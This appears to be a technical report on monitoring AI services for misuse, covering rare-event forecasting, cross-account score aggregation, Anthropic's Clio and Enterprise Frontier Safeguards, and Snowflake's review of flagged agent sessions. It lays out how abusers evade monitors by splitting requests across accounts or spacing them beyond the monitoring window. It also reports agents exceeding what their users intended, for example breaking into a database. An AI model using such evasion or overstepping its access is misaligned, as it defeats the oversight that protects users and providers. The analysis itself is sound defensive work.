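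1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers, and set the first level at the shortest of these.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that takes the answer below the level, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat with higher levels until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target length, then multiply the shares.

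For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the target was 6,000 tokens. The levels were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. A tenth of the prompts in each round reached that round's level, and 23.3% of the last group reached the target. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. It required 3,700 prompts. That many random prompts would have produced, on average, less than one answer of at least 6,000 tokens.

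Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones. They measured only excessive length and, on the open models, repetition, both of which waste computing power. They did not test misuse, and adapting the method to it may be difficult. Length increases gradually, so the method can always select the longest tenth of answers. A judge of harm would give most answers the same lowest score, leaving the method no way to rank them. A provider might get around this by using a classifier's raw score as the measure of severity.

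The estimates also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. RARETRAP builds each prompt from 40 tokens, chosen using a mathematical map of a small model's vocabulary. Switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their figures should be read as a way to compare models on the same prompts, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". They compared four estimates with direct sampling and found good agreement, but did not do this for much rarer events.

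### Comparing the forecast with live traffic

A forecast gives a monitor an expected rate to compare with the observed one. This is most useful just after a release, when the provider has no record of the new model's normal behaviour. CUSUM, for example, requires an estimate of how often an event occurs in normal traffic, and a simulation can supply the first one.

Suppose the provider forecasts 4 bad replies per 100,000 and checks 100,000 live replies a day with the same grading model. If the forecast is exact, chance will produce 11 or more bad replies on only about 1 day in 350. But if the true rate is 1.5 times the forecast, which is the median error in OpenAI's tests, counts that high will occur on about 1 day in 23 even when nothing unusual is happening. The alarm level must therefore allow for forecast error as well as chance. A count far above it could mean a new jailbreak, a change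 in what users ask, or a faulty simulation, as with calculator hacking.

Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment and using the line to estimate how long the risk will stay low. In the earlier table, the worst of 100,000 queries should elicit the behaviour about 1 time in 60. If one of the first 100,000 live queries elicited it 1 time in 5, a rate expected only after about 20 million queries, the provider would have good reason to think its traffic was more dangerous than its test queries.

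These methods don't identify which requests to block. Deployment Simulation produces a rate for the whole service, and the line predicts that a dangerous query will arrive, but not which one. Importance sampling assesses individual queries, but at 500 samples per query, the example service would have to generate 5 billion extra answers a day. Even then, a high elicitation probability shows a weakness in the model, not the user's intentions. An innocent question can have a high probability if it draws out dangerous details, and a blunt request for a weapon has a probability near zero if the model always refuses.

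## Finding misuse spread across many conversations

Someone can divide a harmful project into steps that each look ordinary, so a provider can often learn more about a user's intentions from an account's full history of requests than from any single one. Similarly, when one person or group runs a campaign through many accounts, a provider can often learn more by examining the accounts together than by examining each alone.

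### Two hundred mildly suspicious requests

Suppose the example service has 1.5 million accounts that each send 200 requests a month, or 10 million requests a day in total. On the bell-curve scale used earlier, harmless scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. One account is working through a harmful project in small steps, and its scores average 0.5. A typical request from this account scores higher than only 69% of harmless requests. The highest of its 200 scores will be about 3.2, but roughly 200,000 harmless requests a month score higher than that.

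The account stands out when the provider adds up its 200 scores and divides by √200, as in Donoho and Kipnis's method for grouped signals. The combined scores of harmless accounts still follow the bell curve, while the account's combined score averages 0.5 × √200, or about 7.1. A threshold of 4.75 catches the suspicious account 99% of the time and flags only one or two harmless accounts a month. A threshold on single requests would have to be about 5.7 to raise equally few false alarms, and there would be a 1 in 60,000 chance that any of the account's 200 scores exceeded it.

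This calculation assumes that all harmless accounts have the same average score in the long run. In practice, a chemistry teacher or a security engineer may score above average month after month for good reasons. Even small differences of this kind matter, because adding up an account's scores magnifies them too:

| Standard deviation of harmless accounts' long-run averages | Suspicious account's distance above normal, in standard deviations | Harmless accounts that score at least as high |
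|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | about 30 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | about 14,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | about 78,000 |

Watching the account for longer hardly helps. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the suspicious account can never score more than 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 standard deviations above normal, however many requests it sends. About 9,000 harmless accounts would still score as high.

A provider can remove much of this difference by comparing each account with its own past. If an account sent 200 harmless requests last month and 200 suspicious ones this month, its average rises by 0.5, about five times the change that chance typically produces. On average, fewer than one of the 1.5 million harmless accounts would show such a rise. This comparison works well for stolen accounts, whose behaviour changes suddenly. It is useless for accounts opened for the harmful project, and it raises a false alarm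 when a student starts a toxicology course.

### Splitting the work between accounts

An abuser can also divide the 200 requests among several accounts. The next table returns to the simple case in which harmless accounts have the same long-run average:

| Accounts used | Requests from each | Average combined score of each | Chance that at least one exceeds 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 7.1 | 99% |
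| 2 | 100 | 5.0 | 84% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.5 | 38% |
| 10 | 20 | 2.2 | 6% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.5% |

Spreading the requests over time has the same effect. If one account sends its 200 requests evenly over ten months, any 30-day window contains only 20 of them.

If the provider knew which ten accounts belonged together, it could combine their scores and get 7.1 again. It cannot find them by trying every combination, because there are too many. Even with no abuse, the ten highest-scoring of the 1.5 million harmless accounts would have a combined score of about 14 by chance, twice that of the real campaign. The provider therefore needs some other reason to group accounts, such as a shared payment card or network address, or similar prompts. Each kind of grouping adds tests, so the provider must raise its alarm level to keep false alarms constant.

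An account can also be too large a group. A business that builds its own product on a model may send the requests of thousands of people through one account. If the 200 suspicious requests are among a million, they raise the account's combined score by only 0.1. Anthropic suggests that such businesses assign each user an ID. They can choose to pass these IDs on to Anthropic in scrambled form, which it says lets it trace violations more precisely.

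### How Clio groups conversations

Similar content can link accounts that share nothing else. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to group conversations by content without deciding in advance what to look for. It has five steps:

1. Clio records attributes of each conversation, such as its language, length and topic. It counts the messages directly and has a language model describe the topic, leaving out private details.
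2. It turns one of these descriptions into an embedding and sorts the embeddings with k-means. This method places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. A model reads some conversations from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
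4. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the remaining groups, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings. Analysts browse them on a map, which they can colour by size, growth or the scores of a safety classifier.

The density sketches can only count similar prompts, while Clio's summaries let an analyst see what a group of conversations is about. When a group looks suspicious, a few authorised members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team can read the conversations and investigate the accounts. Anthropic does not automatically punish users for the group their conversations fall into, since some of them may be innocent.

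A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. If each request at the example service were a separate conversation, covering a full day would cost about $4,900.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations that a model had written in several languages to fit a known set of topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test is good evidence that Clio describes the main uses of a service accurately, but it provides little evidence about how well Clio detects small campaigns, which make up only a tiny part of any broad category.

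Suppose Clio samples a million of the example service's 10 million daily requests and sorts them into 5,000 groups averaging 200 requests each. A campaign of 200 requests would have about 20 in the sample. Even if all 20 landed in the same group, they would make up only about a tenth of it, and the group's title might not mention them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that broad titles can hide important subtopics and that k-means can group rare topics badly. They say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

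### What Clio found

The abuse Clio found was large in scale. In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were coordinating to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. Clio also led staff to several accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text.

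The keyword case is the clearest evidence for looking for misuse across groups of conversations, because even a perfect classifier of single conversations would have had nothing to flag. However, spammers and resellers are easy to find by clustering because they need volume to make money, while someone who wants help with one weapon does not need volume.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected unfamiliar kinds of misuse. In October 2024, it examined conversations in which a new version of Claude operated a computer. Before the US elections that year, it had Claude select conversations about politics and voting, then clustered them. Filtering before clustering raises the share of relevant conversations, so smaller groups are more likely to appear. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

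Grouping conversations can also reveal a classifier's systematic mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Agreement on single conversations was probably weaker, because averaging removes much of the random variation.

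| Group of conversations | Mistake by the safety classifiers |
|---|---|
| Job applications and CVs | Often flagged, perhaps because personal details resemble an attempt to track someone |
| Programming questions related to security or networks | Several groups wrongly flagged |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures | Often flagged |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed |
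| "Uncensored" novels with extreme sex and violence | Only 60% flagged |
| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | Only 31% flagged |

A provider that finds such a mistake can correct it for thousands of conversations at once. But Tamkin and colleagues treated Sonnet's ratings as correct, so some of the apparent mistakes may be Sonnet's own. A model with the same blind spots as the classifiers would also miss their mistakes.

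### Why privacy rules hide small groups

Clio's privacy rules conflict with the search for rare misuse. In its ordinary research use, Clio discards any group that comes from only a few accounts, so it would discard the account with 200 suspicious requests even if that account's purpose were obvious. Tamkin and colleagues also count information as private if it could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees, and the same rule would protect a small group planning an attack.

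An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries when all the privacy steps were in place. When Anthropic searches for abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check of the summaries, and it can trace results back to accounts. Users' privacy then depends on restricting who may see the results.

The noise that differential privacy adds creates a stricter version of the same conflict. As *A One-Pass Private Sketch for Most Machine Learning Tasks* defines it, an analysis is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Suppose each record is one account's entire history, and the result is an alarm:

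P(alarm with the account) ≤ e^ε × P(alarm without it).

With ε = 1 and a false alarm probability of 1%, no private alarm can detect a single abusive account more than 2.7% of the time. For a group of m accounts, the limit is e^(mε) times the false alarm probability, which is 20% for three accounts and 55% for four. For five or more accounts, the formula gives a value above 100%, so it sets no limit on detection. These limits follow from the definition of the privacy guarantee, so a better algorithm cannot exceed them.

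A private version of the RACE sketch adds noise to every counter. With 50 arrays and ε = 1, the noise typically shifts a prompt's count by about 10. That hardly matters for a cover letter with a count of 424, but it hides the difference between counts of 0.3 and 3. The paper observes that noise does the most damage where few people contribute. This amount of noise also protects only single requests. To hide whether an account with 200 requests took part, the sketch would need 200 times as much noise, which would typically shift each count by about 2,000.

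Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy for Clio because its guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries. In any case, these limits concern results that leave the protected system. Inside that system, a provider can let software examine small groups without adding noise, while restricting what people see.

### Stolen keys and long campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations that need to be examined across many requests rather than one at a time. The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole companies' keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets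 your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually, so a provider has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed.

In another case, a suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI to register domains, send phishing emails and sort stolen data. Its AI agents also checked whether security products detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Companies do some of these tasks legitimately, such as registering domains or testing whether software triggers an antivirus program, so the purpose is much clearer when a reviewer sees the tasks together.

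Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical. It also caught all of them, so they cannot show what share of such campaigns it misses. The report attributes no malicious cyber activity to Anthropic's most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. This may be because the safeguards work or because attackers using those models went unnoticed. Three weeks of attacks with a stolen key suggest that detection can be slow, although the thieves may have stopped using the key for a reason other than detection.

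### Monitoring data that the provider does not hold

Anthropic excluded organisations with zero-retention agreements from Clio, but has since decided that its most capable models need monitoring across requests for these customers too. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each exchange and immediately discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts. This was the reason for Anthropic's 30-day storage rule of June 2026, which many companies in regulated industries found difficult to accept.

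Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta on 23 November, lets Anthropic keep monitoring traffic while each company stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company must still keep the data for 30 days, and that Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of it. The software looks for signs of stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that it can reveal agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into a database.

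When the software detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which contains the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). The customer's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back within seven days. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot read the conversations. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the customer's staff cannot read the encrypted safety records directly either, so they probably have to look up the transcripts in the company's other logs.

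EFS therefore keeps both small groups and precise counts. It protects privacy by limiting what people can see, while software reads everything. This could work well for detecting a stolen key at a single company, because the software can compare the company's traffic with its past traffic and the company's staff know what work is normal there.

The design is weaker against activity spread across companies. Attackers could use keys stolen from ten companies and leave a tenth of the evidence in each company's storage, just as they could split requests among ten accounts. Anthropic promises correlation "across time and accounts", but its announcement does not explain how EFS would connect accounts at different companies. Alerts from several companies' monitors could help, but in this example each company's share of the activity might be too small to trigger one.

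Detection is also limited by how far back the monitoring looks. Anthropic has not said how long its monitoring window is, and Help Net Security notes that this matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out. When records are stored for 30 days, software that reads only those records may miss anything older. It could keep a running total for each account, as CUSUM does, but that total would itself be a long-term record of the customer's behaviour.

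EFS covers requests through Anthropic's main programming interface, but not uploaded files, batch job results, or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, in which Anthropic runs the agent for the customer. The omission of agent sessions is notable because agents carry out long sequences of actions, which are hard to judge one step at a time.

OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. The system searches related interactions for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or responses. Customers can keep the data themselves or have OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys the customers control.

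Anthropic's announcement gives no recall or false positive rate for EFS. The customers' reviews could eventually provide a figure for precision, but measuring recall would also require someone to review conversations that the software did not flag.

### Reviewing 610 flagged agent sessions

Snowflake, a data storage company, has published figures from a review of this kind. Its detector reads the full record of an agent session, including the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and their results. It puts these in order, splits long sessions into overlapping parts, sends suspicious ones to a separate stage for judgement, and then combines the findings into one result for the whole session. Snowflake designed the detector mainly to find people using agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised work.

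Snowflake ran it on a fixed set of internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions in detail:

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible detection | 2 | 0.3% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved case turned out to be real. Most false alarms came from work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The commands can be identical, and the difference is whether the person had permission. Analyzing the session more closely can't determine that, so Snowflake plans to give its detector information about who owns a system and what each person may do there. This is also a reason to let customers review their own alerts, as EFS does, because a model provider rarely knows who has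 permission.

The confirmed cases included both misuse by people and agents that exceeded what their users had asked for. Some were attempts that other controls had already blocked. If each of the 610 reviews took half an hour, one person would need about 38 working days to finish them, or nearly two days per confirmed case.

Snowflake also mentions 98.2% accuracy for a faster version of its detection. As Erbacher's objection to accuracy implies, that figure means little unless we know how common dangerous sessions were in the test.

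Snowflake warns that its review results do not represent accuracy in production, because the detector chose the 610 sessions. For the same reason, the results can't be used to estimate recall. Even if Snowflake checked 300 random unflagged sessions and found none dangerous, by the rule of three, 100,000 such sessions could still include 1,000 dangerous ones, compared with the 21 it confirmed.
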